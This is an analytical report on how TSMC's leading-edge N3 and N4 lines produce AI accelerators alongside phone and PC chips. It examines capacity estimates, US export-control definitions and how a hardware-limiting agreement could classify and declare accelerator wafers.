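# Separating AI accelerator output from phone and PC chips in leading-edge fabs

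## How phone, PC and AI chips come off the same production line

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures chips that other companies design, including most accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models in data centers. It also makes the processors in iPhones and many laptops, in the same factories and on the same kinds of machine. If an international agreement limited AI hardware and tried to count accelerators at the point of manufacture, it would have to separate them from phone and PC chips, either in the factory's accounts or on the factory floor.

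A fab is a chip factory, and a leading-edge fab mass-produces chips on the most advanced processes. TSMC groups its processes into generations, or node families. The two that matter most for accelerators are N3, also called 3-nanometer, and N4, which TSMC developed from its 5-nanometer process and reports under that heading. The nanometer figures are generation names and no longer give the size of any particular feature. Each family has variants. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility* (2022) listed five for N3: the original, now usually called N3B, then N3E, N3P, N3S and N3X. A newer family, N2, is in its early stages.

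### From blank wafer to packaged chip

A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. Each blank wafer that enters the production line counts as one wafer start. Machines then build circuits on its surface one layer at a time, first the transistors and then the wiring above them. For a typical layer, one machine lays down a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive material called resist. A scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at larger scale. A developing step washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts into the film where the resist is gone. The wafer is then cleaned, and the process repeats for the next layer.

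The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm fab costs* puts the first N3 variant at about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number in the 5-nanometer process. Meishi Journal's *3奈米晶圓廠建廠時程大解密* gives a total of 1,500 to 2,000 steps for a 3-nanometer wafer, counting every deposition, etch, clean and measurement. So a wafer returns to the same groups of machines dozens of times, and between visits it waits in a queue with other customers' wafers. Wafers travel in sealed carriers, in batches of up to 25 called lots. The factory's production software tracks each lot, sends it to its next machine and loads the settings for that step.

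When the last layer is complete, the disc leaves the line as a finished wafer, called a "wafer out". A test machine touches fine probes to each die (one chip's worth of circuit) and records which ones work. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer up, and the good dies go on to packaging, which gives them electrical connections to the rest of the device. Phone chips and accelerators take different routes at this stage. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's iPhone processors going into a thin package with memory stacked on top, while Nvidia's go to a different TSMC packaging line, CoWoS, which places high-bandwidth memory beside the processor.

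Cycle time is the time from wafer start to wafer out. Public evidence on it for N3 is thin, and the only figure specific to 3-nanometer production is three to four months, from Meishi Journal. That is not a strong source, but the figure fits with remarks from better-placed ones. 3DTested's *TSMC's First 3nm ICs in Q1 2023, 3nm Extended Node Incoming* put modern processes at over 100 days. It also quoted TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who told analysts to expect N3 production in the second half of 2022 but revenue only in early 2023, because of the cycle time. For the next generation, van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reported a typical 120 days. That number comes from Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer that markets itself on its speed and has some interest in making the norm look slow.

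Three to four months is a reasonable working figure for the time a wafer spends in production. With that cycle time, a fab that starts 170,000 wafers a month has roughly 500,000 to 700,000 unfinished wafers inside it on any given day (starts per month multiplied by months in process). The wafers finished in October mostly reflect decisions about what to start in June or July.

### What changes between a phone chip and an accelerator

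The scanners, etchers and deposition machines are general-purpose tools. Whether a wafer becomes iPhone processors or accelerators depends mainly on the mask set, the dozens of plates that together print one design. Every design needs its own set, and switching a scanner from one product to another means swapping the plate.

Chips of very different sizes can come off the same production line. A current EUV scanner exposes a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², then steps to the next position and repeats. A mask for a phone processor of around 100 mm² carries several copies of the die, while a mask for a very large accelerator carries a single die that nearly fills the rectangle.

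The recipe for each step, which lists settings such as the light dose, gas mixture or etching time, also changes. Many of these settings belong to the process variant and carry over from one design to the next, with some tuning for each product. Changing the variant can also add or remove whole layers. N3E, for example, has far fewer EUV layers than N3B, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some variants belong to one customer. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for instance, use 4NP, a version of N4 that TSMC tailored for Nvidia. Other variants are used for both AI accelerators and phone and PC chips, such as N3E, which Apple buys and Google uses for its TPU v7 accelerator.

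TSMC's own account supports this. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Wei how demand in AI data centers divided among general-purpose processors (CPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) and custom accelerators (XPUs). Wei gave no number, but said that they all use "the same kind of leading-edge technologies" and that TSMC works with customers to allocate wafers and balance the ratio. By this account, the machines do not fix how a node is divided among products, and TSMC decides and revises the division with its customers.

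Where the products do differ sharply is in how many come off each wafer. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. That overstates the count, because rectangular dies do not fit neatly into a circle and some of those at the rim are incomplete. The second term takes off a correction for them: the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die.

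For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor, the first term is 707 and the second is 67, which leaves about 640 dies. For a die of 800 mm², close to the scanner's limit, the terms are 88 and 24, which leaves about 65. The larger die has eight times the area, but the wafer holds nearly ten times fewer because larger dies waste more silicon at the rim. These counts exclude defects, which widen the gap further because a single flaw can spoil a much larger piece of silicon. Chip designers recover some of that loss by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest. Some products also use more than one die. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two dies of about 800 mm² in one package, so a wafer without defects would supply about 32 packages.

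The same 10,000 wafers could therefore become 6.4 million phone-sized dies or 650,000 accelerator dies. Counting chips can give a quite different impression of what a fab mainly makes than counting wafers.

### Who shares the lines

Until recently, N3 was a process for phone and PC chips. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple alone once filled more than 70% of its capacity. Chiam and colleagues describe 2026 as the year all the main accelerator families move to N3. The table is based on their account of who makes what.

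| Company | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone processors A17 to A19; Mac processors M3 to M5 | N3 variants |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8 Elite phone processors | N3 |
| MediaTek | Dimensity phone processors; some car and PC chips | N3 |
| Intel | Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors | N3 |
| Nvidia | Blackwell accelerators | 4NP (N4 family) |
| Nvidia | Rubin accelerators; Vera server CPU | N3P |
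| AMD | MI350X accelerators; supporting dies of the MI400 | N3 (the MI400's compute dies use N2) |
| Google, with Broadcom | TPU v7 accelerators | N3E |
| Amazon | Trainium3 accelerators | N3P |

Meta's MTIA accelerators follow the same path in smaller numbers, and the networking chips that tie accelerators together are moving to N3 as well.

The N4 family has a similar mixture. Besides Blackwell, it is used for Apple's A16, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, MediaTek's Dimensity 9300 and the processor dies in AMD's Ryzen 9000 desktop chips. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, cites the research firm TrendForce as saying that AI chips moved from 4-nanometer to 3-nanometer processes between late 2025 and 2026, before high-end phone and PC processors had moved to N2 in large numbers. Both groups therefore needed N3 capacity at the same time, which caused a shortage.

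Much of this production also happens at Fab 18, a complex in Tainan in southern Taiwan that is TSMC's main N3 site. Kundojjala and colleagues trace the A18 Pro, the A19 Pro and the M3, M4 and M5 to its 3-nanometer lines, and count 4 customers at the fab in 2020 and 45 in 2025. Apple and Nvidia lots probably pass through the same individual scanners, because a contract fab gains from sending each lot to the next suitable machine that is free, but this evidence doesn't prove that they do.

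Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is moving certain process layers to other fabs to get more output from its N3 lines, so some wafers described as made at Fab 18 may be made mostly, but not entirely, there.

### How much N3 there is, and who gets it

TSMC publishes its total wafer shipments but does not break them down by node, so the available N3 capacity figures come from the trade press and its contacts among suppliers. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), published by the Korean outlet iNews24, relayed a report from Taiwan's *United Daily News* of 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, with 180,000 planned for the end of 2026 and 210,000 for the middle of 2027. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) gave 160,000 to 175,000 for the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26*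 (2026) relayed a report that TSMC could reach 180,000 two to three months early. The analyst blog Global Semi Research expects over 200,000 a month by the end of 2026 in Taiwan alone. These reports agree that capacity is growing and roughly agree on its size, but several may draw on the same few suppliers, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

A production line's capacity is somewhat flexible. Chiam and colleagues expect N3 lines to run above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

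The evidence for the expansion itself is stronger. TSMC said in July 2026 that it was adding three N3 fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting some 5-nanometer tools to N3. It added a fourth fab to the plan in October. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives Wei's dates for the two Tainan fabs as the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* gives the third quarter of 2027 for Arizona and 2028 for Japan.

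Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI-related chips take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. This category includes accelerators, the CPUs that sit beside them in servers, and networking chips, so accelerators alone take a smaller share. Phones and PCs take most of the remaining 40% in 2026, with phones using 437,000 wafers. If N3 output averages about 160,000 wafers a month that year, which is a guess based on press figures, phones account for a little under a quarter of the total, and PC processors and other products for perhaps a sixth.

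These figures come from a commercial model whose workings are private, and SemiAnalysis published the 2027 figure as a forecast in March 2026. The forecast assumes that phone makers move to N2 on schedule and accelerator makers keep buying. Later reporting is consistent with these figures but doesn't give a new split. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) wrote in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit had obtained more N3.

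TSMC's own accounts are more reliable but less informative. They break down revenue by type of customer product ("platform") and, separately, by process. The figures below for the last quarter of 2025 come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), those for the second quarter of 2026 from the July call, and those for the third quarter from Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026), a Japanese report of the company's results.

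| Share of TSMC revenue | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 55% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphone | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| 2-nanometer* | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3-nanometer* | 28% | 30% | 33% |
| 5-nanometer, including N4* | 35% | 33% | 28% |

*Share of wafer revenue.

TSMC's "high-performance computing" category covers much more than AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* describes it as running from entry-level PC processors and game-console chips to the largest accelerators, and Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026) notes that it includes Apple's Mac processors. TSMC reports revenue by platform and by process node separately, so its accounts do not show what share of N3 or N4 revenue comes from each platform. This leaves very little evidence of how N4 production is divided. The 5-nanometer share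 of revenue is falling, which fits with accelerators moving to N3, but Chiam and colleagues expect Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026, so much accelerator production must remain on N4.

A node's share of revenue is also a poor measure of its share of wafers. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). At 160,000 to 180,000 wafers a month, N3 would account for only 11 or 12% of that total, while bringing in a third of wafer revenue.

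### Production declarations

An agreement to limit AI hardware would need figures that neither TSMC nor its analysts now publish. In a production declaration, a fab or its government would regularly state how many wafers the fab started and finished and what those wafers carried, and inspectors could then check the statement. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires something comparable for civilian chemical plants. For AI, such agreements exist only as proposals, and the published ones leave most of the detail to annexes that nobody has written. The N3 figures show why the parties would want accelerators declared separately. Counting every N3 wafer in 2026 as an AI wafer would overstate AI-related output by about two thirds, if Chiam and colleagues are right, and accelerator output by more. A ceiling on the total would also limit phone and laptop chips, which the parties would have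 no wish to do. It would also fail to detect the change that matters most to them, since a fab could switch wafers from phone chips to accelerators without changing the total.

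## What makes a wafer an accelerator wafer

A fab can declare its accelerator wafers separately only if the agreement defines an accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and notes that an agreement must specify which chip types to track. It covers only AI accelerators and leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to later research. That scope is reasonable for a general study of enforcement, but a fab that makes all of these chips has to put every wafer in some class.

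Timing makes the definition harder. A fab would ideally classify a wafer when it enters the line, but the properties that best identify an accelerator belong to the finished product. No one can test a chip from the wafer for another three to four months, and it takes longer still for the chip to have memory attached or for a buyer to install it. At wafer start the fab knows the process, the customer, the mask set and the die size, and it relies on the customer to tell it the rest.

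### Computing performance

The most direct test is how much arithmetic a chip can do. US export controls use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of these steps. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so including bit length keeps the score roughly steady across lengths. If a chip handles several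 lengths, the highest score counts. The calculation adds up all the processing units on the chip and ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros (sparsity).

Nvidia's H100 accelerator performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The main US control category starts at a TPP of 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the dies with non-planar transistors. This condition covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers.

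Advertised speeds can be misleading. Nvidia markets its RTX 5090 gaming card at 3,352 trillion "AI operations" per second, but that figure assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Without sparsity, the rate is 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 6,700.

TPP is a good measure of a finished chip but is much harder to apply to a wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that it can be difficult to assess performance from a design file, and that contracts may prohibit a foundry (a fab that makes other companies' designs) from analyzing the file. The TPP available at wafer start therefore comes from the customer. TPP also measures only arithmetic, while many AI tasks depend just as much on how quickly a chip can read its memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on sales to China for some chips with both a TPP below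 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named Nvidia's H200 as an example. US law therefore has several TPP thresholds, each for a different purpose, and a production agreement would need to choose its own.

### Simpler tests

Transistor count is easier to check because the foundry can estimate it from information it already has. Under the US rule, the foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This may greatly overstate the true count, but if the estimate is below the limit, the true count is too. For close cases, standard software can count the transistors in the design file.

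This test is weak because it measures size, and many large chips have nothing to do with AI. Published density estimates for N3 range from roughly 200 to 290 million transistors per square millimetre. At those densities, the main US threshold of 30 billion transistors corresponds to a die of about 100 to 150 mm². A 100 mm² phone processor therefore falls just under the threshold, while most larger chips exceed it, whether or not they are designed for AI.

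High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a much more specific sign, since phones and ordinary PCs don't use it. But the memory comes from other factories, and the packaging line attaches it after the wafer has left the fab. An agreement would also need to define HBM by what it does, because a manufacturer could change the name or depart from the industry standard. The US definition covers any stacked or packaged memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, whether or not it follows the standard.

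Package type has the same timing problem and is less reliable. Most accelerators use TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting EMIB, a competing method from Intel, to different degrees. A definition based on CoWoS would miss those chips, while one based on advanced packaging in general would also include Apple's largest Mac processors, which join two dies.

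The fab knows its customer from the start, but several customers buy more than one kind of chip. Nvidia, for example, orders accelerators, gaming chips, server processors and switch chips. End use is closer to what the parties care about, but it may not be decided until long after the wafer is finished. Apple runs some of its AI services on servers built with its own chips, which belong to the same family as those in its computers.

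The last option is a list of part numbers. It leaves little to argue about when the parties sign it, and the fab can match each entry to a mask set before the first wafer starts. But every new design makes the list out of date, so the agreement would need a rule for unlisted products. If the fab could count them as ordinary chips by default, renaming an accelerator would be enough to keep it out of the count.

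### The US foundry rule

The United States already requires foundries to classify the chips they make. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, after TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through another company's orders. Earlier guidance told foundries to look closely at products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits, and that customers might misdescribe them. A customer could also order a die just below the transistor threshold and have a different company package it into a more powerful product. The bureau concluded that controls would work better if they relied on properties a foundry can verify. A foundry knows the process node immediately and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

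The rule begins with a presumption. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export or transfer a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that this is a controlled data-center chip. All logic wafers from N3 and N4 lines meet that description, including those with iPhone processors. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

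- An approved or authorized designer attests to a TPP and performance density below the control limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably because transistor counts in ordinary chips are rising too. The text gives no figure for 2028. One paragraph applies the presumption to chips "below" these limits, which looks like a drafting error because the explanatory part of the rule has "exceeding".

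The bureau approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Intel, Broadcom, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, based on factors such as their compliance record, ownership and history of buying advanced chips. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries can be "authorized" if they supply information about themselves. The foundry then sends the bureau a quarterly report with the names and quantities of the controlled chips it sells them. The bureau also approved 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor.

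All the main N3 customers are approved designers, so for nearly every wafer from those lines, the customer's word can overcome the presumption. In practice, the outcome depends more on who the customer is than on what the chip is. This suits the rule's purpose of stopping unknown companies from passing off accelerators as something harmless, but it would suit an agreement between rivals much less well. If China wanted to know how many accelerators TSMC was making, the US government's vetting of Nvidia would give it little reason to accept Nvidia's word.

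The presumption itself would be more useful in an agreement, since it places the burden of proof on the fab. But *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS and co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, pointed out that the rule also covers chips with other functions. A harmless chip could fail to get permission because nobody suitable had attested to its performance. The analysis also found that most of the compliance work falls on the fabs.

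The rule still appears to be in force, though its status has been unclear. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce a companion regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained that this left doubt about whether TSMC could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks, and asked the bureau to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) suggests that it does. Designers would have had to apply for approved status to stay authorized after 13 April 2026, and the amendment moved that date to 31 December. The bureau is unlikely to have extended a deadline in a rule it had abandoned, but the extension is little evidence of how strictly it enforces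 the rest of the rule.

### Hard cases

The table shows how four tests apply to chips that are hard to classify. Entries marked "probably" are guesses, and the others are based on the makers' published specifications and each chip's general function.

| Chip | TPP of 4,800 or more | Over 30 billion transistors | HBM | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera processor | No | Yes | No | AI servers |
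| NVLink and Ethernet switch chips | No | Probably | No | AI data centers |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Yes | Yes | No | Gaming |
| Apple M3 Ultra | No | Yes | No | Desktop computers |
| Tesla AI5 | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Cars and robots |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes | Yes | No | AI data centers |
| AMD MI400, N3 dies only | Not by themselves | Probably | After packaging | AI data centers |

Vera and switch chips such as NVLink 6 and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 fit best in a separate class for other AI-server chips. They do little of the arithmetic that TPP measures, but an AI data center cannot run without chips of this kind. Counting them as accelerators would inflate the accelerator count without giving the parties any more information about computing power. Leaving them among phone and PC chips would hide useful evidence, because each server design needs them in fairly fixed proportions.

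Gaming GPUs are harder to classify because the same die can go into different products. Nvidia also uses the RTX 5090's die in a server card, and wafers for the two products may be physically identical at wafer start. US rules exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the seller did not design or market them for data centers. Above that level, a gaming chip is controlled but can qualify for a license exception. An exporter can apply this distinction to a finished product, but a fab would have to declare the wafer before Nvidia had decided which product to make. It is therefore safer to classify the die by its most capable use.

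Apple's M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors across two dies, more than many accelerators, but its total processing performance (TPP) is well below the 4,800 threshold. Performance is the right test here because size would group the chip with accelerators. The test may not keep working, since Apple began adding matrix-multiply units to its graphics cores with the M5 generation, and a large enough version could approach the threshold.

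Tesla designed AI5 for its cars and humanoid robots, but Elon Musk has said that spare chips could go into data centers. Under a definition based on end use, no one could classify those chips until Tesla decided where to use them, perhaps after it had them in stock. Chiam and colleagues add that Tesla is developing the chip with both Samsung and TSMC. The parties would need to ensure that both companies classify it the same way.

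Some accelerators have no HBM. Cerebras makes a single chip out of almost an entire wafer and keeps the working memory on the same silicon. Its WSE-3, which TSMC makes on its 5-nanometer process, has about 4 trillion transistors and is built for AI, but a test based on attached memory would miss it. Counting dies per wafer wouldn't work either, because each wafer yields only one.

A fab that classified each die by its own performance could miss wafers that accelerators need. AMD's MI400, for example, uses N2 for its compute dies and N3 only for its supporting dies, so the fab would report no MI400 wafers on N3, even though AMD cannot build the product without them. Classifying dies by their final package would include the N3 wafers, but anyone who then converted wafers into finished accelerators might count each MI400 twice. It would be better to list supporting dies under their accelerator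 and use only the compute dies to estimate how many accelerators the line has produced.

### How much the definition changes the count

This choice makes a large difference on the N3 lines. Chiam and colleagues do not break down their figure of just under 60% for AI-related chips in 2026, so estimating the share for accelerators alone requires an assumption. Nvidia pairs one Vera host processor with two Rubin accelerators, each with two very large dies. If Vera needs about as much silicon as one of those dies, accelerators take four fifths of the combined area. Including switches would lower that share, while including other companies' accelerators may raise it, since their host processors often come from other production lines. Four fifths is therefore a rough guess, and anything from 70% to 90% seems possible.

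| What counts | Share of N3 wafers, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accelerators only | About 48% (42–54%) |
| Accelerators, host processors and networking | Just under 60% |
| All chips with over 30 billion transistors | At most about 77% |
| All advanced logic chips, as in the US presumption | 100% |

The 77% is everything except phone chips, if N3 output averages 160,000 wafers a month. It is an upper limit because some smaller PC and networking chips would have fewer than 30 billion transistors. At the same output, the first two definitions differ by about 230,000 wafers a year. Chiam and colleagues' 2027 forecast of 86% would become about 69% if accelerators still made up four fifths of that share.

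A fab could report any of these figures for the same output. If one party counted only accelerators and another counted everything in an AI server, their totals would not be comparable. A ceiling based on the broad figure would also allow many more accelerators than one based on the narrow figure.

### Can anyone draw a clear line?

The most detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives two answers on whether AI chips can be told apart from other chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its notes on definitions say that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips." Its notes on production monitoring accept that some of the processes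 used for AI chips also make smartphone chips, but say that "the chips themselves are easily differentiated."

These statements are about different things. People can tell an H100 from an iPhone processor, and Scher and colleagues limit their claim to current chips "as a snapshot". They mention two signs, large HBM capacity and specialized matrix-multiply components. A legal category has to last for years and cover chips that nobody has designed yet, including those that companies design to fall just outside it. This has already happened with the first US export controls, set in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened them a year later because it had learned that chips outside the limits offered nearly comparable performance for AI training.

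Even as a description of current chips, "easily" is a little too strong. Cerebras's chips have no HBM, recent phone processors contain matrix-multiply units, and a gaming GPU has much in common with an accelerator. Scher and colleagues themselves write elsewhere that it is difficult to discern a chip's function from its outward characteristics. The claim is also about chips. A bare wafer has no memory attached, so how much an inspector could learn from one is a separate question.

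The formal definition from Scher and colleagues doesn't settle which chips count. It covers specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", with examples that include GPUs, TPUs and neural processing units (NPUs). It may also cover hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so a gaming GPU could qualify because of its capability even if it wasn't intended primarily for AI. Most new phone processors contain an NPU as one block among many. Scher and colleagues say that an annex would have to define the term more precisely.

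This hardly matters for most of the draft, which regulates clusters instead of chips. The draft uses the H100 as a unit of computing capacity and requires monitoring for any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, a combined TPP of 253,184. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, are linked by fast enough connections, or work together on the same tasks. There is also a limit on total memory. By combined TPP, 38 RTX 5090 cards in one room would exceed the threshold, whatever Nvidia designed them for, while a single card at home would not.

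The cluster rule sensibly avoids an argument about definitions, but it doesn't work in a fab, where no wafer belongs to a cluster yet. The draft's article on production still requires inspectors to track new AI chips from fabrication onward, and it allows the agreement's governing council to limit how many the parties make each year. Neither provision can be applied without defining AI chips as a class, which the cluster rule avoids doing.

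A fab could instead declare the total computing capacity of its wafers without sorting them into classes, but phone chips would inflate the total. Apple has quoted 35 trillion operations per second for the neural block in recent iPhone processors. If those are 8-bit operations, each processor has a TPP of at least 280. A wafer with 640 of them then adds up to about 11 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 65 for a wafer of H100-sized dies. The 437,000 phone wafers that Chiam and colleagues expect in 2026 would add nearly five million H100-equivalents, although nobody can practically train a large model on chips scattered among millions of phones.

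A workable annex would probably have to classify designs. Before ordering a mask set, the customer would register the design, list any other dies in the finished package, and state the package's TPP. The fab would treat the design as an accelerator unless the customer showed otherwise, and every wafer printed with that mask set would take the design's class. Inspectors could later measure the performance of the first packaged chips and correct the earlier declarations if the customer's figure was wrong.

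## What a declaration of wafer capacity can and cannot split

Once customers have registered their designs, a fab can look up the class of every mask set it uses. It then has to match those classes to a wafer count, but people use "capacity" for four different counts.

Installed capacity is how many wafers a month the machines could process. Planned allocation is how much of that capacity the fab has promised to each customer for a future period. Wafer starts and finished wafers are counts of what the fab has done.

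Reports about N3 often fail to distinguish wafer starts from finished wafers. TrendForce gave 180,000 a month in late 2026 as wafer starts, while 정 gave the same number as monthly production. At a fab with steady output, the two would match, apart from scrap. But 정's figures show N3 growing from about 125,000 to 180,000 wafers a month over 2026, and a wafer spends three to four months on the line, so finished wafers would trail starts by roughly 14,000 to 18,000 a month.

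### Where the product class comes in

A scanner can print any design, so an hour of its time has no product class until a particular lot uses it. Installed capacity is the total of those hours across the line, converted into wafers, so it can't be split by product class either. A fab that declared 45,000 wafers a month of "accelerator capacity" would be declaring how it plans to use its machines, and it could change that plan without moving any of them.

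Even the conversion from hours to wafers depends on what the fab makes. Suppose the EUV scanners on a line can expose two million wafer layers a month. They can handle 80,000 wafers if each needs 25 EUV layers, or 100,000 if each needs 20. A figure for installed capacity therefore means little unless the fab also states the process variant.

A fab can split its planned allocation by class of chip because it knows which designs its customers intend to make, but this split is only a plan. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported that phone companies had placed orders assuming unit sales would grow by a few percent, although there were already signs that sales would fall by more than a tenth. A fab that had based its declared split for the year on those orders might soon have had to revise it.

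When a fab starts a lot of wafers, its production software assigns the lot to a design, which determines whether the wafers are classed as accelerator, phone or PC wafers. The wafers are still blank, so their class exists only in the software's records until the first exposure prints part of the design on the silicon. After that, the fab can finish, hold or scrap a wafer, but it normally cannot turn a phone wafer into an accelerator wafer. A finished wafer has dozens of layers from the same mask set, so it keeps the class it started with. A fab can therefore split its wafer starts and finished wafers by class, but it can only give a total for installed capacity.

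### Specialized machines and mixed wafers

Some machines do serve one class of chip more than another. Before a machine processes customers' wafers, the fab has to test and approve it for each recipe, and it may approve only some of its machines for a variant such as Nvidia's 4NP. If the capacity of those machines were counted as accelerator capacity, the figure would describe the fab's current arrangements rather than a lasting limit, because the fab could approve more machines or send other customers' wafers through the approved ones.

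The capacity of a machine that every accelerator needed and no other chip used would be more informative. It would cap accelerator output, though it would not show how much of it the fab had used. The closest examples come after the wafer is finished, in advanced packaging and memory.

Wafers that carry several designs have no single class. Mask sets are expensive, so customers who need only a few prototypes often share one, and the fab prints all their designs side by side on the same wafers. There are few of these wafers, and a declaration could list them on a separate line.

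A customer could also combine products on one wafer in volume production. The area that a scanner exposes at once has room for a 600 mm² accelerator and two 100 mm² phone processors. Two-thirds of the dies on such a wafer would be phone chips, but accelerators would take up three-quarters of the silicon. The safest rule would put a wafer in the accelerator class if any of its designs belongs there, and require the fab to list how many dies of each design are on the wafer.

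Some wafers could also change class during production. Designers sometimes ask a fab to hold wafers once the transistors are complete, in case they can fix a fault by changing only the wiring. A phone processor and an accelerator have too little in common to share transistor layers, but two versions of the same GPU, one above a performance limit and one below it, might share them. The fab should declare such wafers as the more capable version until it has printed the wiring.

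### Why the total keeps moving

A declaration also needs a reliable total, which is hard to establish for N3. Nominal capacity is the output a fab uses for planning, and it assumes a particular product mix and some allowance for maintenance, breakdowns and test wafers. If the fab loses less time than it allowed for, it can exceed 100% of nominal capacity, as Chiam and colleagues expect N3 to do in the second half of 2026.

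Inspectors who treated the nominal figure as a physical maximum might wrongly suspect a false declaration when a fab reported 105,000 starts against a capacity of 100,000, or wrongly assume that a fab reporting exactly 100,000 could not start more. An undeclared 5% would be 5,000 wafers a month, enough for about 160,000 accelerators the size of Nvidia's Blackwell if no dies were defective.

Sending wafers to another fab for some of their process layers causes a different error. Suppose fab A starts 100,000 wafers in a month and sends 20,000 of them to fab B, which adds several layers and sends them back. If B records every arrival as a start and every departure as a finished wafer, the two declarations add up to 120,000 wafers when only 100,000 exist. The total can also be too low, if A stops counting wafers when they leave and B doesn't count them because they belong to A.

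Each wafer should have one home fab, which alone declares its start and its completion. Other fabs would record it as a transfer in and a transfer out. When inspectors added up the fabs' declarations, the transfers would cancel except for wafers still in transit. This would correct the wafer count but not the capacity figures. If fab A sends wafers to fab B for some steps, A's output depends partly on B's machines, so an inspection of A alone would underestimate how much A can produce.

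Converting N5 machines to N3 can cause double counting. If a fab updates its declared N3 capacity when the conversion finishes but its declared N5 capacity only once a year, the same machines count toward both figures for months. A register that listed each major machine under one node family at a time would prevent this.

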